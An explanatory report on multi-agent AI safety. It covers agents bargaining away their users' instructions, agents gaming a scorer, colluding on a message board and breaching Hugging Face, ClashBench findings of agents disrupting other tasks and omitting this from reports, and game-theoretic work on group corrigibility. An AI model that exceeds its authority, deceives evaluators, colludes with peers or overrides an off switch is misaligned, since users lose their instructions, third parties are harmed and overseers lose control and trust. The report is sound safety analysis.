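4. Rust won. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded ownership of the codebase and gave up their users' instructions.

This is the clearest observed case of agents renegotiating ownership and goals together. In the furniture maker's system, Wednesday's swap changed only who did the work, and Thursday's recommendation changed only the goal. Here, one agreement changed both, because the Go agent could not accept the Rust agent's ownership of the codebase without giving up its own goal of migrating it.

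None of the agents had the authority to make this agreement. The Go agent's user had chosen Go, and that instruction did not imply permission to accept another language if a rival's version ran faster. The consent of all three agents does not make the agreement valid, because the two losers gave away something that belonged to their users. The Rust agent kept its original goal, but its exclusive claim to the codebase depended on concessions that the others had no authority to make.

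The losing agents could still look committed under Cohen and Levesque's definition, which lets an agent drop a goal once it believes the goal will never be achieved. After the contest, the Go agent could reasonably have believed that the backend would never be written in Go, but it had helped cause this by agreeing to abide by the result. An agent that can bargain away its goal and then drop it as unattainable is not reliably committed to any goal.

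The choice of measure also matters as much as the contest itself. Programmers often choose Rust for its speed, so suppose a speed test gave Rust an 80% chance of winning, Go 15% and TypeScript 5%. By accepting this test instead of drawing lots, the TypeScript agent would have cut its user's chances from 33% to 5%, even if every measurement was accurate. Tests of how easily the company's staff could maintain the code might have produced a different winner.

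Some disputes between agents have a correct answer, and evidence can properly settle them. *CLASHarness* (2026) generates computer tasks in which an agent receives competing claims from other agents, and a "decisive value" somewhere in the files or messages shows which claim is true. The agent has to find that value and act on it, for example by correcting a configuration. But when agents disagree about which programming language to use, a speed test can only show which version is fastest, and someone still has to decide whether speed should determine the choice.

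### What three users would gain or lose

The three instructions could have come from three team leaders at one company, each with a reasonable aim and unaware of the other two requests. The first wants Rust because the backend is too slow. The second wants Go because her team will maintain the backend and knows the language well. The third wants TypeScript because the company's website already uses it.

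| Team leader | If the agents hold a contest and Rust wins | If the agents stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | Gets the migration, but the others may challenge it later | Waits, and may lose the argument |
| Go | Loses the migration and has to maintain code in an unfamiliar language | Waits, but can explain the maintenance problem before anyone decides |
| TypeScript | Loses the migration and any say in the choice | Waits, and can argue for TypeScript or accept another language |

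The Rust team leader benefits most if the result stands. Even he would gain less than the agents' agreement suggests, since the company might discover a month later that nobody can maintain its new backend and ask for another migration. The other two lose their preferred languages and, unless their agents promptly report that they have conceded, the chance to object while changing course is still easy. Anthropic does not report what the losing agents told their users.

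If the agents stop and ask, the Python backend can remain in service while the team leaders talk. The delay hurts all three, especially the Rust team leader, who would have won the contest. But the company learns that it has issued contradictory instructions. That could matter more than the choice of language, because the company might otherwise do the same thing again the following week.

The losses would be smaller if one person had given all three instructions by mistake. That person presumably wants a single working backend and might not mind much which language it is written in. A contest would produce that backend, although the person may still have preferred Go for reasons the agents never heard.

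The decision belongs to someone responsible for the whole backend, or to all three team leaders together. Asking only the Rust team leader would not be enough, because he has no more authority over the other two requests than his agent does.

How an agent asks can matter too. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes a simulated negotiation over firewood, food and water in which one agent invented a two-minute deadline to press its user to accept a deal, and threatened to finalise the deal itself unless the user objected in time. A similar warning about a switch to Rust would leave the user no real time to object, so silence would not amount to consent.

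### Is a truce a good outcome?

The strongest case for peaceful settlement is the harm agents did without it. Agents that fought for four hours damaged each other's work and threatened a system that all three users needed. A contest at least stops the damage and leaves one user with a finished migration. If the conflict starts at night and nobody will read a message until morning, some form of settlement is clearly better than letting it continue.

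Negotiated rules can also help agents share resources fairly. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents separate programs to rebuild, each under a private deadline, and one machine that only one agent could use at a time. To get a turn, agents bid credits, explained why they needed the time, sent each other private messages and voted on the order. The study covered eight models and more than 1,500 runs.

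The agents developed informal rules based on reputation, precedent and returned favours. Some agents that had bid more still let one with an urgent deadline go first. Some gave up an advantage to honour an earlier deal, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." These rules appeared mainly with newer frontier models and depended on the agents remembering earlier tasks. Older and cheaper models relied more on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first.

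Kumar and colleagues had given their agents permission to negotiate, and the agents traded time on a machine while each kept its own programming task. An agent that gives up a turn may finish later or do worse, but it still works on its user's request, whereas the Go and TypeScript agents traded away the request itself.

This difference changes the value of keeping a promise. Agents that honour deals are easier to work with, and a contest has little point without some confidence that the losers will accept the result. But the losing agents harmed their users' interests by keeping their word. An agent that reliably honours agreements with its peers can therefore do more damage than a less reliable one when it makes an agreement it has no authority to make.

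*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) offers a possible reason why the losing agents gave in so graciously. It argues that developers have mostly trained and tested agents to help whoever they are talking to, and have largely neglected their ability to defend an absent principal against the other party in a conversation. In the contest, the agents dealt with each other while their users were absent. However, Anthropic did not test this explanation, and in some episodes the same agents had earlier defended their instructions fiercely.

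The agents may also lack the information they need to choose well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, and individual agents held the facts that favoured the better one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In the backend dispute, the Go agent might know that the maintenance team uses Go but never mention it once the conversation had turned to speed. The agents might not even have the relevant facts, because a team leader who asks for Go has no obvious reason to explain the choice to a coding agent.

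Agreement between agents can harm other people even when it benefits the agents' principals. Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete to sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny using a public list. The agents avoided conflict, but in a real market their customers would have paid higher prices.

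*The Agents Called a Truce* similarly argues that communication in general amplifies any existing match or mismatch between the agents' immediate aims and their users' wishes, so smoother coordination can carry a group further from what the users asked for. It describes the contest as a successful truce but a failed delegation, because the power to accept the finished work had passed from the users to the agents. This seems right for the two losing users, although the Rust user got what he had asked for.

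A contest can also hide the original mistake. People will notice a fight that takes down a server, but a contest leaves a working backend, a set of performance figures and no obvious sign that two other people had asked for something else. If agents can remember that earlier contests worked, they may start holding them routinely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a danger because an informal pattern can become entrenched once enough agents follow it.

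Ideally, the agents would stop fighting immediately, undo the damage and leave the choice of language to someone entitled to make it. They could still run the performance tests and send that person the results when asking which language to use. The results would be useful evidence, and the person could decide how much speed matters. This would take hardly any more work than letting the tests settle the choice.

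Anthropic wants agents to make important decisions without supervision, but also to know when to stop and defer to a human. Agents can usually settle among themselves which one edits a file first. But the choice of language was the main thing each user had asked for, so a person needed to make it.

### Evidence since August 2026

Press coverage, such as TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, focused more on the sabotage than on the truces. As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, but a larger study has examined how agents behave when another task obstructs theirs.

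*ClashBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models from six developers on 268 conflicts. In each, an agent received a task that needed something another task was already using, such as computer memory, a locked file or a meeting room. The agent's permissions allowed it to disrupt the existing task, but nobody had authorised it to do so. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other one failed. Claude Sonnet 5 did this least often, in 25.2% of runs, while one setup using Qwen3.8-Max did so in 61.2%. In one case, an agent that needed a room for a client meeting cancelled another team's regular meeting and reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

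Agents interfered on purpose in 68.5% of runs in which they explicitly recognised the conflict and 36.1% of runs in which they did not, so failing to notice the conflict does not explain most of the interference. When agents told the user about the conflict, they interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs and left the decision to the user in 19.4%. Counting how often agents report a conflict to a human would therefore greatly overstate how often they let the human resolve it. The same problem could affect Anthropic's truces if some of the agents that asked for help had already settled the conflict.

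Xie and colleagues also examined the final messages from runs in which an agent had deliberately displaced another task and completed its own. In 31.9% of these messages, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. A team leader whose migration had been displaced this way would get no warning from the agent responsible.

An added instruction to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference only slightly, from 57.1% of runs to 49.9%. Telling agents that they could stop other processes if necessary raised it by about 8 percentage points.

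These figures come from a stress test and do not estimate how often such conflicts occur in practice. Most cases ran only once for each setup. Another model judged whether the interference was deliberate, and it agreed with a manual check in 98% of 50 sampled cases. The existing task was usually an ordinary program, which could not object, retaliate or propose a contest, whereas Anthropic's agents faced rivals that could do all of these. Some of those agents' willingness to negotiate may therefore have come from meeting resistance. If so, a user with no agent to defend their work would be in a weaker position than any of the three users in the migration experiment.

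## When agents leave their own task for a group's project

In the migration experiment, many of the agents at first defended their own users' instructions. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI set their own assignments aside far more readily. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and meant it to work alone, but the agents found one another, took up projects that other agents proposed, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

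*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains the most detailed evidence of how this happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

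They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They identified roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files directly, and the rest of the total is an estimate for entries they could not classify. The figure of 700 comes from an AI model's reading of the transcripts and includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as searching for Hugging Face passwords and access keys.

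OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. It cut some details of how it trained the main model involved and limited word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

A bigger weakness may be that no person could read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The other 95% ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question because OpenAI had deactivated it.

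### How separate agents came to share a project

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into a target program using one particular flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Some agents had enough budget to run for days.

The agents all used the same internal service to install software, and some noticed traces of others there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to post a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many were still looking for genuine solutions, and some with identical tasks formed teams. By 10 July, most messages were about how to get a passing score on impossible tasks by deceiving the scorer, the automated system that marked the agents' work.

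Other agents had the same idea independently. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account by one of the investigators, describes three more boards on the same service and at least two places on the open internet where agents communicated. One board had started five hours before the main one but attracted less interest. If the main board's founder had been unable to post, the agents might still have formed a group on another board.

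About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of its findings, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this successor "the new boss", but the founder had no authority to pass on, and the successor could direct the other agents only because they accepted its assignments.

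The successor sent hundreds of these assignments. While active, it accounted for about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

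The agents also developed rules for ownership. An agent could declare itself the owner of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it for taking over. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

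In the first of these transfers, the teammate was considerate by the group's own standards. It gave notice, waited and followed precedent. But the owner's claim to the work came from other agents, so neither the owner nor the teammate had any authority that traced back to OpenAI.

The Hugging Face attack began as a side project. The board's founder had spotted a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anyone had login details. Another agent took up the search and found working credentials on 10 July. Early the next day, it found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. An agent that had been working on something else judged this more important, switched to it and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of others followed within hours. The attack drew in over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time, although some may have taken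 part only briefly.

New coordinators emerged during the attack and divided the work into "lanes". The successor issued some related assignments but was not one of the main leaders, and it appeared to lose interest when the attack produced nothing useful for its own project. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

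Most agents that joined did so without an assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
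| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or the group had divided it up | 25 |
| To get a target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that carried them out or make its own task impossible to complete. Others produced results only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so it could never use them. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

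One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the scorer would disqualify it anyway and that the results would save hundreds of others. The agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It seems to have decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but others persuaded it that its own chances were already close to zero. An earlier volunteer agreed to a test that might crash it and never reported back; its transcript ends just after the test.

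Many of the agents that volunteered believed they had little to lose, because they had seen answers obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to discover this from their transcripts and fail them. OpenAI's set-up did not actually check for this. An agent that thinks its own task is hopeless gives up less by leaving it than one with a real chance of success, so these cases don't show that agents generally put the group first.

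The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment reached the opposite conclusion. It prepared to run the experiment on itself but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work, because it decided that the risk to its own task outweighed what the group would learn.

### Agents that refused

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused outright. It noticed that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets, judged this malicious and decided to avoid it. The other agents that did not join may have run out of budget or been busy with something else, so it would be wrong to count them all as refusals.

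More often, an agent objected to part of the plan. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but continued to use stolen credentials. Another found a way to send email and considered asking a dataset's owner for access, but first asked the group for consent. Another member of the group vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into granting access), and the agent that proposed it complied.

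Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that some agents objected for ethical reasons, but others carried on in their place. This is another form of reassignment, and it removes much of the protection a principal might expect from an agent's willingness to refuse.

The agents that refused also did not tell anyone at OpenAI. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to misconduct, but none did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it but did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns with the group on the message board.

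### Why they joined

**Blocked tasks** are the best-supported explanation. The founder's first message asked for help with an impossible task, and the transcripts show that agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks too. OpenAI similarly found that agents spent considerably more time on the board discussing extremely difficult challenges, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents rarely "gave up", even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls such tasks "difficult tasks without a safe exit".

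However, a blocked task was not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and 30% of them had impossible tasks, 6,000 were blocked, yet only about 1,200 used the board. The real proportion of blocked agents could differ, because OpenAI may not have spread its agents evenly over the tasks. Some blocked agents probably ran out of budget before they found the board. Others may have kept trying or submitted a failed attempt. It would be useful to know how these agents differed from those that joined.

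Agents may have treated their peers' conduct as permission. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is direct evidence that the agent considered its peers' conduct, but weaker evidence that their conduct caused it to continue. A model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influences its behaviour, and the agent also gave the task's impossibility as a reason.

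Agents joined quickly, which fits this explanation. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that the attack worked. But instead of copying their peers, the agents may have each decided separately that a working attack was worth joining. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to give similar agents the same opportunity without telling them that others had taken it.

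The agents on the board were also an unusual sample. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson says he believes the agents influenced one another, but that it is not yet clear how strongly. He points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so it may have welcomed a justification for what it was already doing. An agent that had been working honestly might have reacted differently.

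Training could have taught the agents to defer to one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that "subagent training" played an important part. This training teaches a model to work under an orchestrator, which normally acts on the principal's behalf. A message on the board from an unfamiliar agent could look much like an orchestrator's instruction, and a model trained to carry out such instructions might follow it without checking who sent it. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, add that OpenAI trained the main model to be more persistent than many others and to collaborate more with other agents.

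This explanation of the incident's cause is plausible but remains conjecture. The investigators heard it from one OpenAI researcher and had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. The transcripts show that agents deferred, but not where they learned to do so. The explanation could account for agents that followed assignments or felt bound to obey the collective, but only a quarter of the sampled agents joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. The others apparently chose to join, which looks more like initiative than obedience.

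An incident involving another company's model could help test it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 on tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The model also attempted a real attack by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

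Anderson considers this coordination less serious than what happened at OpenAI. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training but says this needs confirming. If so, both cases would fit the training explanation; otherwise, something else must be able to produce the behaviour, perhaps a more general habit of using any helpful resource. He also does not say in his summary whether the Mythos 5 agents gave up their own tasks for one another, so the case is better evidence of unauthorised cooperation than of a change of goal.

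### Were the goals new?

On one reading, the agents never changed their goal of passing ExploitGym but pursued it too literally, ignoring limits that any person would have taken for granted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* is close to this view. It attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which implies that the models were still pursuing their tasks, but by the wrong means. The table of motives also supports this reading, since almost every agent in the sample wanted information about the scorer.

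The other reading is that the group took on a project that no principal had set. OpenAI's findings give this some support, since Engadget quotes the company as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the main causes. Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to free-ride on the group. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a commentary on the company's technical report, Mowshowitz (2026) complains more generally that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not.

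The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate two changes. OpenAI told each agent to break into a program using a specified flaw, and told it that any other method would fail. An agent that looked for a way to deceive the scorer had replaced that task with the goal of getting a passing score. The instructions ruled this out, so the agent was not taking them too literally. Many agents made this change before they found the board, so the group cannot have caused it in those agents.

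The second change was from getting a passing score to helping the group. If the group's work could have advanced the agent's own goal, as it could for most participants, then helping was merely a new subgoal. For example, an agent that joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked might have used that information in its own submission. The attack was then a subgoal of passing, but the agent had already substituted passing for the objective in OpenAI's instructions.

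Agents that knowingly ruined their own runs to get information for others, however, were pursuing a different objective, because nothing they learned could improve their own score. This holds even for those that thought their task was hopeless, since that belief could justify giving up their goal but not taking on a new one.

A defender of the first reading could argue that these agents only widened their goal from passing one task to getting as many agents as possible to pass, but even then they expanded their mandate without permission. Helping hundreds of others might look like a better way of serving OpenAI, since all the agents were taking the same test for the company. But OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, and it had not made any agent responsible for the others' results.

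Both readings are therefore partly right, and the published figures do not show how many agents each describes. A general way to deceive the scorer would have helped both an agent and its peers, so most of the transcripts cannot show whether helping itself or helping its peers mattered more to the agent. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack gave both reasons. It hoped that other agents' records might contain something useful for its task, and added that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

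How to prevent a repetition depends on the agents' motives. If they joined only to pass, an acceptable way to report an impossible task would remove most of their reason to join. If some had come to value the group's success for its own sake, the same measure might stop a group from forming, but it would do less once one existed, because its members could still recruit agents whose tasks were feasible.

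### Do such groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that unauthorised groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, which would make the groups more dangerous. He concedes that the evidence from the OpenAI incident is mixed, but expects the tendency to strengthen as models become more capable.

Anderson argues that groups of agents will tend to have ambitious goals. An ambitious goal takes more resources than a modest one, so an agent pursuing one is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. He finds the incident consistent with this because the agents mostly sought each other out after getting stuck.

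But these agents got stuck on unambitious tasks because the tasks were faulty. More capable agents could not have used the specified flaws either. Whether Anderson's prediction holds therefore depends on why agents get stuck in future. If developers remove faulty tasks and models can do most of the others, the agents that still need help may be those with the most ambitious goals. But groups could keep forming around small, unreachable goals if faulty tasks remain common.

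The second part concerns what happens inside a group, and Anderson calls it more speculative. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to win others over, so ambitious goals should spread further. He acknowledges that this did not happen at OpenAI, where the agents "stayed focused on the unambitious goal of acquiring the answers" to their tests. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals would spread more readily than others if agents tried equally hard to spread both. He cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risk of harmful ideas spreading between agents is currently easy to reduce, but he suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

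The investigators' account supports his view that the group's methods became more ambitious. In three days it went from asking for ideas about one task, to looking for a cheat that would work on all of them, to attacking another company. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. But the account also counts against him, because the group's aim limited these methods to some extent. The successor had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and appeared to lose interest when agents found no connection. Wijk and colleagues also attribute the fall in activity against Hugging Face on 12 July partly to the lack of useful results and partly to the sudden end of many runs. A group that had come to want access for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest.

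In his third part, Anderson expects that when groups are broken up, deliberately or by accident, the survivors will be the most persistent and covert, and therefore the most ambitious. As an example, he says OpenAI cleared an earlier message board without realising it was there, and agents later created another.

In this example, it seems more likely that similar models in similar circumstances formed a new group than that the old group outlasted its message board. The agents that built the July board belonged to new runs, and OpenAI says that replacing the service on 6 July erased the old messages. The agent that started the July board appears to have worked out for itself that it could leave messages on the service. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

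Training could still connect one group to the next. Anderson notes that some OpenAI models encountered the message boards during training, and that accounts of the incident will almost certainly appear in the text used to train later models. If training rewarded models that benefited from a board, it could strengthen models' tendency to form groups even though no particular group survived. He does not expect a large effect from this one incident. Such training would favour models that are good at forming groups, but Anderson would need a further reason to think that those groups would seek more.

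The available record covers less than a week of the group's activity, and most of its leading members stopped abruptly in the middle of the attack, so it is poor evidence of how a group's goals develop over months. It does show that a group can do serious damage without an ambitious goal, since these agents broke into another company's systems to find out how a test was marked.

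## Whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible

When a group of agents takes up its own project, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the people responsible for the agents need to be able to stop it. Even if developers train every agent to accept correction, the group may still be hard to correct.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They argue that cooperation isn't the default. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and keeps the same goal, so it has an incentive to resist shutdown or alteration. A corrigible agent must meet at least four requirements:

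1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. It may therefore create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

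Under the fourth requirement, an orchestrator that stops on command is not corrigible if subagents it created carry on. Soares and colleagues show that this requirement is hard to meet. They examined "utility indifference", a method that adjusts an agent's payoffs so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. This is meant to remove any reason for the agent to prevent a press, but it also removes any reason to prepare for one, for example by ensuring that its subagents would stop too.

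In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose the agent values the project at 100 without code that makes the machinery halt on command, and at 99 with it. The agent will leave the code out, however much damage the machinery could do after a shutdown.

Soares and colleagues found no method that met all their requirements. They also warn against making an agent protect its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

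*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims a guarantee of corrigibility that extends to agents that create other agents. The design keeps five aims separate (deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself) and weights them so that the task can never outweigh deference. The proof covers agents built this way, but today's language-model agents do not have separate, ranked aims that a developer could inspect.

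### Why an agent might let a person stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent unsure of what a person wants has a reason to accept an off switch, even if it does not value obedience for its own sake, because the person's decision to stop it is useful information.

Suppose an agent is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action. Its expected payoffs are:

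- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Wait:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person will allow a good action and veto a bad one. By contrast, *The Off-Switch Game* shows that an agent which takes its objective as given has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational.

The figure of 6 depends on the assumptions that the person knows whether the action is good, always decides accordingly and can be consulted without reducing the payoff. It also depends on the agent's payoff being the same as the person's. If consulting the person reduced the payoff by more than 4, for example because of the delay, the agent would do better to act at once.

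Human error weakens the argument too. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so waiting is better than acting only when *e* is below 40%. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so the agent will wait only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. An agent could therefore stop deferring as it learns more, even though its supervisor's judgement has not changed.

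*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* reaches a similar conclusion about a related model, in which an agent learns what a person wants by working with them. The agent is corrigible if they interact only once, the person is rational and feedback is free, but minor changes to these assumptions can make it incorrigible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) questions how the original game represents the person. It replaces the error-prone human with a rational one whose preferences are random, which makes it easier to calculate the agent's best choice under different beliefs.

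### Two agents that can ask for supervision

With two agents, the value of asking a human also depends on what the other agent does. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents and a human supervisor. Each agent can choose one of two actions itself or ask the human to choose between them. The agents have beliefs about which payoffs apply and how likely the human is to choose well.

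Dable-Heath and colleagues call the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

The paper compares one case to two industrial robots that are unsure which of two resources each should process. Both robots and the human receive the same payoff, but the robots don't know which column of this table is true.

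| Assignment | Payoff in version 1 | Payoff in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both process resource A | 3 | 3 |
| Robot 1 processes A, robot 2 processes B | 4 | 1 |
| Robot 1 processes B, robot 2 processes A | 1 | 4 |
| Both process resource B | 2 | 2 |

If both versions seem equally likely, the robots' best option without asking a human is to process A together, for a payoff of 3. If both ask a human who always chooses correctly, they get 4. In the model, a human who fails to choose the best option chooses the worst one. Given these payoffs, each robot does best by asking, whatever the other does, if the human is right more than two-thirds of the time.

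The results are less intuitive when the agents might be in a situation like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends on the other's. Under some beliefs, the agents become less inclined to ask the human as the human becomes more rational. Both agents still ask under a range of beliefs.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the defender believes its supervisor is fully rational and shares its aims, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make it ask the supervisor. If it believes the supervisor chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone.

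Dable-Heath and colleagues conclude that designers can keep agents corrigible by giving them suitable beliefs. This is useful for software with explicit probabilities, but nobody can simply set a language model's belief about its supervisor to a number such as 80%. They also expect agents to be less corrigible when there are more actions or adversaries, because the human's advice is then less informative.

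### How corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible when put together. Each agent can act, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The agents choose at the same time without communicating. They all receive the same payoff but may have different beliefs about what it will be. One human oversees them and knows the true payoffs, but sometimes chooses badly, especially when the options are close in value.

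An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other agents are switched off. A group is corrigible if every agent waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no agent in any equilibrium would do worse by waiting.

The main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. If both run, they split the budget, so the joint profit is 40% of what the first campaign would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. The table gives agent 1's expected payoff first, then agent 2's.

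| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 waits, because its expected payoff is 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. Agent 2 also waits when agent 1 is off, so each is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch, which raises its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also prefers to launch, which raises its expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to launch and override the human's off switch, although both would have higher expected payoffs if they both waited.

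An agent that waits gives the human a chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching prevents this. The example depends on human error, because waiting could never be worse than launching if the human always chose the best option.

Both agents are only barely corrigible to begin with. If either expected its own campaign to earn more than 0.5, it would launch without asking. Agrawal and colleagues report that the same failure appears under several other ways of combining payoffs and call it the norm, but their published plots show it only for the 40/60 split.

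They also prove that when a group's payoff is the sum of its members' separate payoffs, the group is corrigible exactly when each member is. This holds for any number of agents and any beliefs with well-defined averages. If the joint profit were the sum of the two campaigns' separate profits, for example, the other campaign would contribute the same amount whatever an agent did, so it would not affect that agent's decision.

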